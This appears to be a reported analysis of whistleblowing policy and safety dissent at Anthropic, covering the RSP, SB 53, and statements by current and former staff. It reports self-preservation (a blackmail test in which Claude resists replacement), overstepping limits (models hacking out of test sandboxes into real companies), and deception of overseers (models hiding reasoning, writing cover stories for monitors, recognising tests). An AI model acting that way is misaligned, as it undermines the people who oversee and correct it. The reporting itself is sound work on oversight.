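The February 2026 change matters most here. Under the earlier policy, the engineer who feared recklessness might have reported that training had continued without a required safeguard being ready. Today he could see the same thing and have no grounds for a formal report. The July change is smaller, but it affects how many people can notice that a test is missing.

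Some of the loosening is defensible. Anthropic lengthened the testing interval in 2024 because it found that a three-month interval made teams test more often instead of testing better, which is plausible. The February rewrite also created new duties, such as publishing Risk Reports on time, and staff can report the company if it neglects them. Overall, though, the rewrite shifted what staff can report from whether Anthropic has made a model safe towards whether it has explained itself properly.

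The RSO rules on reported breaches of the RSP and also proposes changes to it with the chief executive. The board approves those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The RSO can therefore suggest dropping a rule that the company has been reported for breaking. Changing the rule would not excuse an earlier breach, and because Anthropic has to publish each revision by the day it takes effect, the change would be hard to hide.

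### What California requires

Since January 2026, Anthropic has also had to follow *California SB 53* (2025), a law for developers of the most advanced AI models. It bars them from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to fix the problem. The law defines catastrophic risk roughly as a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

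Large developers must also run an internal process for anonymous reports. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's summary, sets out the main duties:

- The company must update the person who reported every month on its investigation and on any action it has taken.
- Officers and directors must receive summaries of the reports and responses every quarter, except that a report accusing one of them does not go to that person.
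- Staff must receive written notice of their rights every year and acknowledge it.

The monthly update provides some of what the RSP lacks. The evaluator with the missing test is guaranteed to hear something if her report qualifies under the law, but she may not get a reasoned answer, since "we are still looking into it" would probably count as an update.

SB 53 covers concerns that the noncompliance policy does not, because a dangerous activity qualifies even if it breaks no company rule. That might help the engineer, but "we are going too fast" is a general worry and the law requires a specific danger. His report would be stronger if it named a particular model and said what the model could do and which safeguard is missing. He would also have to be a covered employee, meaning that his job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. Transformer's *Can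 AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that SB 1047, the earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, defined employees more broadly.

The two systems are based on different documents. Anthropic complies with SB 53 through its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, and calls the RSP its voluntary policy. The framework covers cyberattacks, whereas the RSP's current risk thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. An engineer who finds that the company misreported a cyberattack test may therefore have evidence of a legal violation but no clear RSP breach. She shouldn't need to work out which rules were broken before deciding where to send her report.

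An employee who reports only a breach of the RSP may not be legally protected. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes SB 53 as an extension of California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be violations of the law. Breaking a voluntary policy isn't obviously illegal. Anthropic states in its noncompliance policy that it considers these reports legally protected, but AIWI couldn't tell which law this statement was based on and planned to ask. AIWI has also warned that internal policies generally create no enforceable rights unless they say so, because most American technology workers have contracts that let their employer dismiss them at will.

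Anthropic's record on whistleblower protection laws is mixed. It publicly supported SB 53, but according to Transformer, it had criticised SB 1047's whistleblower protections in its letter backing that bill. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing such protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

### Outside assessments

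The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gave eight AI companies' whistleblowing policies scores out of ten in November 2025, shortly before Anthropic published its policy. The top three scores were almost equal.

| Category | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels, access and coverage | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 |
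| Investigation process | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Monitoring of the system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Provisions specific to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Overall | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 |

Anthropic scored well on what people may report but badly on how it handles reports. It scored zero on acknowledging reports within seven days, giving feedback within three months, letting people who file reports appeal, and the independence and resources of its investigators. It also scored zero on making the policy easy to find, though publishing the policy has since partly fixed this.

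Anthropic itself supplied much of the evidence behind the high scores. In its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), the company said that its whistleblowing policy covered credible safety concerns even when no specific policy had been broken, including scenarios in which people lose control of AI. It also said that the people who handle reports could investigate senior managers and bring in outside experts without approval. If that is right, the engineer who thinks training is reckless can file a formal report.

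The survey answers are hard to reconcile with the policy Anthropic published a few weeks later, which covers only RSP breaches and gives the decision to an executive. The answers probably also described other internal policies. AIWI found the relationship between the policies confusing and noted that Anthropic had not made the others public. Outsiders can therefore read only the rules for reporting RSP breaches and must rely on Anthropic's description of the broader channel.

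AIWI welcomed the publication itself, calling Anthropic the first AI company to publish a whistleblower policy without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. That seems a little generous. SB 53's requirement for an internal process was about to take effect, and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which Anthropic had signed, gives publishing a whistleblower policy as an example of a healthy risk culture. Neither required Anthropic to publish its policy, though, and as of January 2026 Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published one.

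AIWI gave more weight to another of Anthropic's promises, to check compliance with the policy through continuous monitoring and internal and external reviews. No other leading AI company had publicly made a similar promise. In January 2026, however, AIWI judged OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive in the industry. OpenAI treats AI safety concerns as a separate category that includes unsafe model outputs and gaps in testing, so its employees don't have to show that the company broke its safety framework.

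The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, ahead of OpenAI's C and Google DeepMind's C-. The whistleblowing policy is only one part of that grade, so we can't infer from it how much publishing the policy improved the company's standing.

Employees may have good reason to hesitate to report concerns internally, regardless of the grades. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets and pays people for useful tips. About 75% of the people whose tips led to successful SEC cases in 2021 had first reported the problem inside their company. Of the documented cases of retaliation, 95% involved people who had reported internally.

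Taken at face value, these figures imply that people who report internally suffer retaliation at about six times the rate of those who don't (95/75 divided by 5/25). The true ratio could be quite different, because the two percentages describe different groups, mostly outside AI. Part of the gap is also unavoidable, since an employer can't easily punish someone for a report it doesn't know about. The gap is still a decent argument for using Navex before putting one's name to anything.

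### Has anyone used it?

Anthropic has not published regular statistics on noncompliance reports. The only public figure is in an appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the company's assessment of sabotage by its models or the documents behind that assessment. Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of RSP noncompliance related to sabotage risks or the measures against them. This answer is self-reported, covers one type of risk and dates from October 2025, when Anthropic had far fewer employees.

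The same review describes a significant mistake in a safety document about which Anthropic had received no formal complaints, so a lack of complaints does not show that a document is sound. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to stop writing down bad intentions without giving them up. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the document. The mistake was not necessarily a breach of the RSP, and perhaps no employee had noticed it.

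METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers by speaking to staff who hadn't seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's.

Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, wants AI companies to publish how often staff use these channels and what comes of the reports. AIWI's suggested measures include the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied reporters were. The anonymous share might be the most revealing, because a high share would suggest that staff trust Navex more than they trust their managers and don't expect a fair hearing if they sign their names.

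## What do current employees say about safety and dissent?

In September 2026, two senior researchers still working at Anthropic publicly agreed, under their own names, with much of a warning from Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned over safety. In November, many more insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI anonymously described their fears to a reporter. Anonymous sources can take bigger risks, but readers can judge what a named source is likely to know and what they stand to lose.

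### Two researchers who agreed with Coxon

Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. When Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* reported that Hubinger put the chance of this at more than 10% "within the next decade", a timeframe several years longer than Coxon's. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and isn't clearly on track to get one.

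Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, posted his own thread and said he was writing in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said they keep building it because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He thinks current techniques can only "nudge AIs towards better behavior" and can't be relied on to align them.

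In the remarks Nolan quoted, Hubinger and Marks confirmed that people at AI companies are afraid and that the technical problem is unsolved, but they did not repeat Coxon's charge that Anthropic is acting irresponsibly. Someone could accept everything they wrote and still want Anthropic to continue its work, believing that a frightened developer is safer than a complacent one.

Hubinger's 10% is also in line with what the company's leaders say, since Amodei has publicly put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%. Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger is more pessimistic than that comparison suggests, because the survey also counted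 outcomes short of extinction and set no ten-year limit.

His remark about having no plan is much harder to reconcile with the official message. Nolan reported that executives at both companies had been claiming that making AI safer didn't inherently conflict with making it more powerful. They also hoped that more powerful models would work out how to build safer successors. That hope is less reassuring when the head of alignment science doesn't think the company has a plan.

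Marks's thread is also in some tension with what Anthropic told Congress. He pointed out that models from several developers had hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies, "even though no one asked them to do this". Anthropic had its own incidents of this kind. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a letter in which the company attributed them to a "misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei has agreed that the company could have handled it better. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a badly configured test can give a model the chance to do something nobody requested. But a reader would come away from the letter worried about the test and from Marks's thread worried about the model.

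Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan to prevent AI from killing everyone is a statement against interest, meaning one that hurts its speaker or weakens the speaker's own case. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time, and an investor who took him literally might well have offered less for them. Some critics suspect AI companies of talking about extinction to make their products sound powerful. That motive is a poor explanation for admitting the company has no plan, but it could explain why someone at Anthropic would say AI might kill everyone, so the percentage he gave is less telling than the admission.

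Marks's remark about seniority bears most directly on dissent and is also the hardest to check. If Marks is right, a junior employee at an AI company who raises the alarm is telling her bosses something they already believe, whereas people usually worry that engineers in a large company can see a danger their managers can't. But seniority may just reflect when people joined. Nolan reported in November that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and early employees have had the longest time to rise. Junior staff may also be just as worried but say less about it, in which case a team leader like Marks would see the same pattern.

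### What happened afterwards

Hubinger's candour gave critics plenty to use, and many employers would resent an employee for that. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, found the replies to Coxon more shocking than the resignation, and titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

Hubinger seems to have kept his job. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, still referred to him as Anthropic's alignment lead on 24 November, eleven weeks after Coxon's posts. This is decent evidence that a senior safety researcher can embarrass Anthropic in public and stay in his post, though it doesn't rule out smaller penalties or show how the company treated Marks.

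Amodei has also made it awkward for himself to punish critics. In October he replied at length to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had listed what he saw as the company's failures. Amodei conceded some mistakes and wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism "basically every day". Mowshowitz, who reprinted the reply, was delighted that Amodei had engaged with the substance. Amodei was talking about outsiders, but after that reply it would look odd to penalise an employee such as Hubinger for criticising the company.

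A junior engineer can't count on the same treatment. Firing the head of alignment science for saying that alignment is unsolved would have made news around the world weeks before a record share sale and helped prove Coxon's point. If an engineer hired in August wrote the same post and her manager quietly stopped giving her interesting work, the press wouldn't hear about it.

Hubinger also took little risk with at least one of his warnings. In another September post, quoting an essay by Amodei, he wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". According to Mills, Amodei repeated the sentiment when the company went public.

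Neither man's posts are evidence that a warning changed Anthropic's plans. The company had paused some training to investigate its models' unauthorised actions, but Nolan attributed the pause partly to wider concern in the industry, including a letter from staff. Nolan also reported that both companies were said to be working on more powerful models.

### A letter, a traffic cone and a blackmail test

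That letter dates from July 2026. Nolan counted more than 1,300 signatories from leading AI companies, including senior researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, while The Philadelphia Inquirer put the number at more than 1,100. The signatories wanted the US government to support a way of deliberately pacing AI development.

So many people signed the letter that their worry is hard to dismiss as the view of a few eccentrics. But signing it was much milder than telling Anthropic to stop. The letter asked for a mechanism to slow every company together, so an employee could sign it while believing that Anthropic should keep up with its rivals until that mechanism existed.

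Readers also can't always tell how spontaneous a named employee's statement is. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was leaving a grant-making organisation to help design Claude's character. He said he was speaking only for himself and that he had shared the post with both organisations' communications staff before publishing it. Sharing a draft isn't the same as asking for permission, but other employees might share theirs without saying so.

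In *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, a profile of Anthropic's societal impacts team for The Verge, Hayden Field found the team's members comfortable voicing opinions and disagreements. The team studies questions such as how Claude might affect elections, and its members talk about the "cone of uncertainty" when they aren't sure about their data.

People who keep such a cone in the office plausibly do argue freely about data, and their work has some bearing on safety. But a researcher who tells a teammate that a result is shaky is doing the team's job, and she would need more nerve to tell a product team that it should delay its launch because of that result.

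An unnamed member of the alignment-science team told Gideon Lewis-Kraus of The New Yorker that the point of one experiment was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results visceral enough to make the risk feel real. In the experiment, Claude acted as an assistant at a fictional company and resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, republished the quotation.

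This remark suggests that staff will talk frankly about why Anthropic does some of its safety research, at least when they aren't named. Anyone who already considered the experiment a publicity stunt could quote it against the company, but the employee probably didn't mean it as a confession, since a test designed to persuade people can still produce a true result.

### The Axios report

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Those models are far more powerful than the public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years.

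The sources fear that people are losing the ability to check what such models do. Developers have relied partly on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that models smarter than their makers could trick them, and that many existing safety methods would then "go out the window".

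Mills's article is about two companies, and several of its claims can't be assigned to either.

| Claim | Who made it | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Many employees doubt that the strongest models can be released safely | More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates | Anthropic and OpenAI together |
| The models are difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests | The same group | Anthropic and OpenAI together |
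| People are debating whether to train new models at all | Sources inside and outside the companies | Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI researchers |
| Executives may choose profits over safety | Researchers and employees who know what releasing the models would mean | Company not specified |
| Executives are out of touch with how severe the risks are | "Multiple frontier AI company employees" | Company not specified |

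What Mills reported in the last two rows could be true even if every complaint about executives came from OpenAI. The doubts about release are easier to connect to Anthropic, because she reported that people inside both companies were debating whether to keep future models internal. Still, readers can't tell how many of the doubters work at Anthropic, or whether two dozen people are typical of their colleagues.

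The complaint that executives are out of touch also seems to conflict with Marks's claim that concern rises with seniority, but the two may be about different companies. Both could also be true of the same executive, who might sincerely believe there is a 25% chance of disaster but not know what last week's tests found. A researcher who had watched a model deceive its monitors might call that executive out of touch.

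The debate about whether to train new models at all is the most important part of Mills's report for judging dissent. The stories that leaders and staff tell about open argument at Anthropic involve smaller disagreements, such as how Amodei phrased something. If people inside the company are now arguing about whether it should train its next model, then its basic plan is open to discussion. But Mills didn't report where these arguments take place, and it matters a great deal whether they happen among friends at lunch or in a Slack channel that Amodei reads.

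An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson said the hardest safety work was still ahead and Anthropic might slow down or hold back, even at a cost. The spokesperson added that the company had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security.

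The point about internal models is a good one, because unreleased models were responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A policy of never releasing the strongest models would not have prevented it. The point also supports the employees who want training to stop, since it means a model can be dangerous before any customer uses it. The quoted reply did not dispute that staff have these doubts, and its only answer to the fear that executives will put profits first was a promise that the company may accept costs.

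### Reporters and evaluators with a view from inside

Journalists have also tried to describe Anthropic from the inside. In *Anthropic Is at War With Itself*, published in The Atlantic in January 2026, Wong portrayed a company that warns loudly about AI's dangers but "can't quite bring itself to slow down". Anthropic loosened the RSP the next month, which fits his description, though its later pauses in training fit it less well.

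Kelsey Piper, a journalist who revealed in 2024 that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, published an account of Anthropic in October 2026. Mowshowitz discussed it in the post that reprinted Amodei's reply to Calvin. He wrote there that Anthropic has worked to build a "relatively strong" safety culture, but that he still thinks it is inadequate.

The value of reporting like this depends heavily on access. A reporter who chooses her own interviewees and meets them without a press officer can learn much more about dissent than one who gets a tour and a list of people to interview. Even a reporter with excellent access normally can't attend meetings about unreleased models, where a safety objection would matter most.

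Outside evaluators can sometimes see more, though they can't always publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely and tell readers where those conclusions depended on evidence it had to leave out.

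METR also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were significantly uncertain about it. Two well-informed employees could therefore read the same results and honestly disagree about how worried to be. Employees who post on X have much less freedom to publish than METR did. They can share their estimates of the chance of extinction, which are of no use to a competitor, but probably not the test results that led to those estimates. That may be why so much public testimony from staff consists of probabilities and general warnings.

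### What a staff survey could add

A survey could reach employees who would never post on X or talk to Axios. Amodei didn't tell Patel whether Anthropic's staff surveys include questions about speaking up. The most useful question would be whether an employee had kept a safety concern to themselves in the past year, and why.

The company would need to break the answers down by team and seniority. If 5% of its 5,300 people had kept quiet about something, that would be 265 people. That might be healthy if they were spread across the company, but alarming if most of them tested its strongest models. The breakdown would also help check Marks's claim by showing whether junior staff worry less than senior staff or just voice their worries less.

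The wording would also matter, as it did in the survey on model use that METR criticised. If asked "Do you feel free to raise concerns?", employees might say yes out of politeness. It would be better to ask them about the last safety problem they noticed, whom they told, and what that person did about it.

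## What do former employees say?

Four former employees have criticised Anthropic under their own names since leaving. The first to join started when the company had about forty people, and the last to leave resigned in September 2026, when it reported having 5,300. All four also give the company credit for something.

Former employees mostly object to Anthropic's direction, which is different from saying that someone stopped them from objecting. Suppose a researcher warns that a model is unsafe. If her manager never passes the warning on, the company has suppressed a concern. If the leaders read it, explain why they disagree and release the model anyway, the dispute is about strategy. She might resign in either case and write much the same letter, but only the first case shows that the company's channels for raising concerns have failed. The second could still do more harm if she was right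 about the model.

### Ivan Vendrov: losing the arguments

Ivan Vendrov's *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) describes events between October 2022 and May 2023, when he held a junior role at the company. He published the memoir more than three years later. He wrote down very little at the time, so he gives the gist of conversations rather than exact words, and he has changed some details to hide people's identities. He also tells readers not to take the memoir as a description of what Anthropic is like now, since the company is huge and he has "very little idea" what happens there.

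Most importantly, Vendrov warns that he chose emotionally intense moments, partly because he remembers them best and partly because sharing them doesn't go against the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. Readers therefore learn about the croissants and the sleepless nights but not much about meetings where people settled plans. If a leader once changed a technical plan because a junior colleague objected, Vendrov would probably have left it out because it would have been confidential and easy to forget.

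He joined hoping to help set the company's strategy for beneficial uses of its models. By November he had found that others had already made most of the decisions. Anthropic was pursuing what he considered boring uses, such as automating customer support, to earn revenue, raise money and train bigger models. He also didn't see how its approach to alignment, training assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, would keep working as models became more powerful.

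At the same time, he thought his colleagues were brilliant and the leadership was "very responsive to criticism". He knew from earlier research that he tended to like his own grand theories too much, so he decided to be more open-minded. "I swallow my doubts", he writes. In December a friend told him he was obviously unhappy. He agreed, but he found the company's arguments very persuasive and couldn't win an argument himself. He concluded that he needed to work harder and find stronger evidence.

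This is unusually good evidence that leaders at early Anthropic answered criticism, because it comes from someone who was miserable there and has since become a harsh critic. It also shows how a company can fail to act on a concern even when nobody discourages it. Vendrov's objection was partly a gut feeling that the company wasn't doing what mattered. His colleagues had a plan they could explain step by step, and some of them had presumably been defending it for longer than he had been criticizing it. People with those advantages usually win the argument, whether or not their plan is right.

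Anthropic could hardly have changed its strategy because a new employee had a bad feeling about it. But early warnings about a new technology are often vague, and a culture that prizes good arguments may filter them out along with mistaken objections. A leader who wanted to catch these warnings would have to help the employee develop the objection. That takes much more effort than rebutting it, and the leader has less reason to do it.

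Vendrov did raise a related complaint with his manager, that he wasn't getting to work on the projects he believed in. The manager advised him to work longer hours so that he could do both those projects and what the organisation needed. Vendrov wrote in his journal, "I guess this is what a high performance environment looks like".

He had another worry that he never turned into an argument. Lying awake at two in the morning, he decided that Anthropic and OpenAI had both given their assistants the personality of a "traumatized bureaucrat" because corporate customers and governments wanted that. He wrote in his journal that he didn't know why this was bad, but it was. He then messaged a stranger on Twitter whose post had prompted the thought, and they talked on the phone. After a later call with that person's friend, he considered reporting the conversation to Anthropic's security team, but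 he couldn't recall having shared anything confidential.

A smaller scene in the memoir shows what people could say in an office of forty. Over lunch, somebody remarked that everyone was there because they were worried about x-risk, short for existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparably bad. A teammate of Vendrov's replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and the conversation moved on. Nobody punished the teammate for the remark or discussed it.

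Leaders also criticised the company, at least over a minor matter like catering. After a sushi chef served the staff as a surprise one evening, one of the founders posted on Slack that it had made him uncomfortable and he would have preferred rice and beans. That openness is pleasant to work around, but it is much easier to be frank about dinner than about whether to train the next model.

Vendrov felt some pressure to conform before he started. The recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, and mentioned that all the founders had done so. He said yes, but he wasn't quite sure whether the job offer depended on it.

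Vendrov published an opinion essay, *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026), on the same day as his memoir. In it he argues that the organisation tries to gain as much power as it can while still looking like "the good guys". He thinks its people want to look good to themselves and to history as well as to the public, and that the company has made serious sacrifices for this. He doesn't accuse them of faking, and he thinks many of them sincerely pursue the good.

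If Vendrov is right, the most effective objection inside Anthropic would be that a decision makes the company look like the villain, even in its own eyes. A warning that didn't make the company look bad, such as that a testing method will stop working in two years, would be less effective. This is a plausible guess about which concerns get heard, but the essay offers little evidence for it. Vendrov does recall that when he worked there, the policy team explicitly aimed to become the US government's most trusted adviser on AI. Elsewhere he openly invents, as when he imagines the founders deciding to start the company in a dusty tent at a festival. The memoir is the better guide to dissent because in it he mostly describes what happened to him.

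### Mrinank Sharma: pressure without an incident

Mrinank Sharma was much more senior. Landymore reports in *Doom and Gloom* that Sharma had been at Anthropic since 2023 and had led its Safeguards Research Team since the company formed it in early 2025. On his last day, 9 February 2026, he posted his resignation letter on Twitter before going to work. He later republished it with a short introduction.

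In the letter, which appears in his *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma lists what he worked on. He studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell people what they want to hear. He developed defences against people using AI for bioterrorism and put them into production. He also wrote one of the first AI safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. So at least some of his safety work affected what Anthropic released, which Vendrov could not say of his own.

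Headlines quoted Sharma's statement that the world is "in peril". In context, it has little to do with Anthropic. Sharma blamed a series of interconnected crises, of which AI was only one. His comment about the company is milder and harder to interpret. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, and that within the organisation "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He had seen the same in himself and in society at large.

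He gave no example of this pressure, and Landymore called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". The pressure could be anything from an executive telling a safety team to approve something dangerous, which would be a scandal, to tired people rushing to meet a launch date, which is a normal problem at any company that sells things. Rushing is still a problem when the product could help someone make a weapon.

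Sharma didn't mention the RSP in his letter, so it's unclear whether it had anything to do with his departure. Anthropic loosened the RSP the month he left, and he may well have known about that change before it became public. But he had worked there long enough to have had many other things in mind.

The most useful part of the letter is a footnote in which Sharma wrote that he had discussed these pressures in greater detail in two internal documents, one titled "Strengthening our safety mission via internal transparency and accountability". He said he would like to share them but that confidentiality agreements prevented him. In the body of the letter, he said he was especially proud of his recent work on "internal transparency mechanisms", which he hoped would help the company live up to its values.

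Sharma therefore put his concern in writing while he worked at Anthropic. The title also implies that a senior safety researcher thought the company's internal accountability needed strengthening, though that doesn't have to mean it was failing. Since he was proud of the mechanisms, he presumably made some progress on them. Outsiders don't know who read the documents, whether anyone replied or whether the company adopted his proposals. Anthropic could clear up much of this by publishing even a summary, and the second document's subject doesn't sound like it would help a competitor train a better model.

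He warmly thanked his colleagues for their kindness, intellectual brilliance and willingness to make difficult decisions. People often write generously when they leave a job, so this proves little by itself. But someone who believed Anthropic had buried his warnings would probably not have praised its willingness to stand up for what is good. He said he hoped to study poetry and practise "courageous speech" next, and then entered a period of silence.

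### Jacob Coxon: a warning about what comes next

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself, and said both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety.

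Coxon told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, which limits how much he could have seen there. The headline on a longer version of Huamani's report, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), listed three years at the company, but that total included his time at OpenAI, which must have been roughly two years and eight months. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (become his to keep), though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

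In the same interview, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. This statement goes against his interest, because it weakens the accusation that had just made him famous. It is also much narrower than his posts. A company can put most of its energy into the race and still carry out every safety check it has promised. He appears to have accused Anthropic of focusing on the race without having seen it skip a promised check.

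However, his statement is only weak evidence that no compromises were made, because he was there for just four months and worked on pretraining. Decisions about which test results are good enough come much later in a model's development, so he probably wouldn't have been present if somebody had waived a test. His statement does count against the idea that compromises were so blatant that any new arrival would notice them.

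He was worried about the future. Mills quoted his reasoning that companies under pressure to race have to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". This forecast is sensible, since people usually skip steps because they are in a hurry, but it could come true whether or not a company's staff speak freely.

Two of Coxon's remarks do come from direct experience. He said that models recognising when someone is testing them had become "just a daily fact" of the work, which makes good test results harder to trust. He also said the company sometimes seemed to have an "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that could help justify pushing ahead. The second remark fits Amodei's habit of comparing rivals to tobacco companies, and is probably Coxon's most useful comment on the culture.

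The Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az summarised more of Coxon's thread in Russian, in an article titled *«Они действительно боятся того, что создают»* ("They are really afraid of what they are creating"). According to the article, Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not yet taken in how large the risk was. He thought people at Anthropic understood it far better, and that this understanding had trapped them. They reasoned that they had to continue, because somebody less careful would build extremely powerful AI if Anthropic didn't build it first.

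According to Vesti.az, he also wrote that a private company shouldn't decide on its corporate Slack whether to begin the final stretch towards such AI. Open debate inside Anthropic couldn't have resolved this objection, because even if Amodei had changed his mind, a private company would still have been making the decision. Coxon couldn't have filed a noncompliance report about it either, because Anthropic has never promised in the RSP to hand such decisions to anybody else.

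His resignation is therefore weak evidence about whether staff can raise concerns. Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with much of his warning, which makes it less likely that he was an isolated eccentric. We can't tell from the posts or the interview whether he took his worries to a manager first or, if he did, what answer he got.

### Shaya Zarkesh: why rivals had to look bad

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to research how to train models to operate computers, and later led a team that built internal research infrastructure. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) explains that he quit around late August 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed. He published the letter on 26 November and updated it on 1 December, after hundreds of conversations with people at other AI companies, in AI safety and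 in the media.

Most of the letter concerns how well-meaning people can talk themselves into things. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Staff believe that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good.
2. Keeping Anthropic ahead therefore seems like a moral duty, as well as good business.
3. Any safety measure that might let a competitor overtake has to clear a very high bar.
4. The case for racing depends on competitors being worse, so staff have a reason to keep thinking badly of them.
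5. Evidence that competitors have improved becomes unwelcome, because it weakens the case for the work staff are proud of.

Whether a delay seems worthwhile can depend on how dangerous staff think competitors are. As a made-up example, suppose staff think there is a 15% chance of catastrophe if Anthropic stays in the lead. A six-month delay would cut this to 12%, but there is a one in four chance that a competitor would take the lead in the meantime. If staff think the chance of catastrophe with the competitor ahead is 20%, the delay lowers the overall risk to 14% (three-quarters of 12% plus a quarter of 20%), so it is worth doing. If they think it is 40%, the delay raises the overall risk to 19%, and carrying on seems to be the responsible choice.

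Anthropic's model and its safety work are the same in both cases. The researcher who asks for a delay could be right about every technical detail and still fail to get one because of what her colleagues believe about another company. Those beliefs are much harder to check than a test result, and her colleagues may rely on them to see themselves as good people.

The competitor's figure might really be 40%, in which case nobody is fooling themselves and Anthropic would be right to turn down the delay. To show motivated reasoning, one would have to find staff who kept the higher figure after the evidence had changed. Zarkesh thinks something like this did happen. He wrote that competitors had come to share many of Anthropic's concerns about AI, which made it harder for him to dismiss the possibility that his own work was harmful.

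He supports the argument with the company's history. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research that made AI more capable at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. He also cites the dropped commitment to pause unilaterally and a reversal over zero data retention, an arrangement in which the company doesn't keep what business customers send to its models. Anthropic had decided to stop offering it but changed its mind, which he attributes to competitive pressure.

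These changes are consistent with his theory, but they don't show what people were thinking. A company might also move in this direction because it learned more, or because staying slightly behind turned out not to influence anyone. Zarkesh acknowledges that the decisions were difficult and that a strong competitive position has real value. He also credits Anthropic with recent sacrifices, including delaying its next large pretraining run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities to safety, so some safety measures have met the bar, however high it is.

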